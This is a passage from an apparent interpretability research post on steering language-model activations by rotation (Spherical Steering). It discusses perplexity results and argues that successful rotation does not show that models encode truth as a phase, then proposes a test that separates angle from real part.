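| 60° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 46° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

Stretching has little effect on the task at any angle, but it nearly halves the perplexity at 46 degrees. That improvement has little practical use, because a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is already badly damaged. At 73 degrees, where steering achieves most of its benefit with modest damage to the model, length makes little difference.

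Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, which leaves room for information other than the steered concept. A simpler explanation is that later blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so stretching the state by 20% reduces the relative weight of those outputs by a sixth. The outputs are probably distorted, because the later blocks read a distorted state. If this explanation is right, shrinking the later outputs by a sixth without stretching the state should give the same improvement.

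### Why successful rotation doesn't imply a phase

These experiments suggest that angle is a good way to control an activation, but the angle they use is between the whole activation and one real direction. A statement's phase is its angle in a plane whose two axes are the same for every statement. Spherical Steering fixes only the truth direction. The second axis, v, points along the rest of the activation, so it differs between statements and can't serve as a common imaginary axis.

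A model could represent truth along an ordinary line and still produce all these results. If a true state is at (1, 0) and a false one is at (−1, 0), they have the same length, as true and false answers nearly do in You and colleagues' data. Rescaling both to length 1 loses no information, and rotating either by 180 degrees turns it into the other. Adding (2, 0) to the false state also turns it into the true one. Vu and Nguyen's plane has two fixed axes, but being able to move a state around a circle doesn't show that the model uses the state's position on that circle.

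An intervention could test the phase view by changing the angle and the real part separately. Suppose a statement's activation has coordinates (1, 0.5) in the proposed plane. Moving it to (1, 3) changes the angle from 27 to 72 degrees but keeps the real part at 1. Moving it to (3, 1.5) triples the real part but keeps the angle at 27 degrees. If the model uses the angle, only the first edit should affect its confidence that the statement is true, whereas if it uses the direction, only the second should. The edits should change only these two coordinates, because normalisation would hide a change in the activation's overall length.
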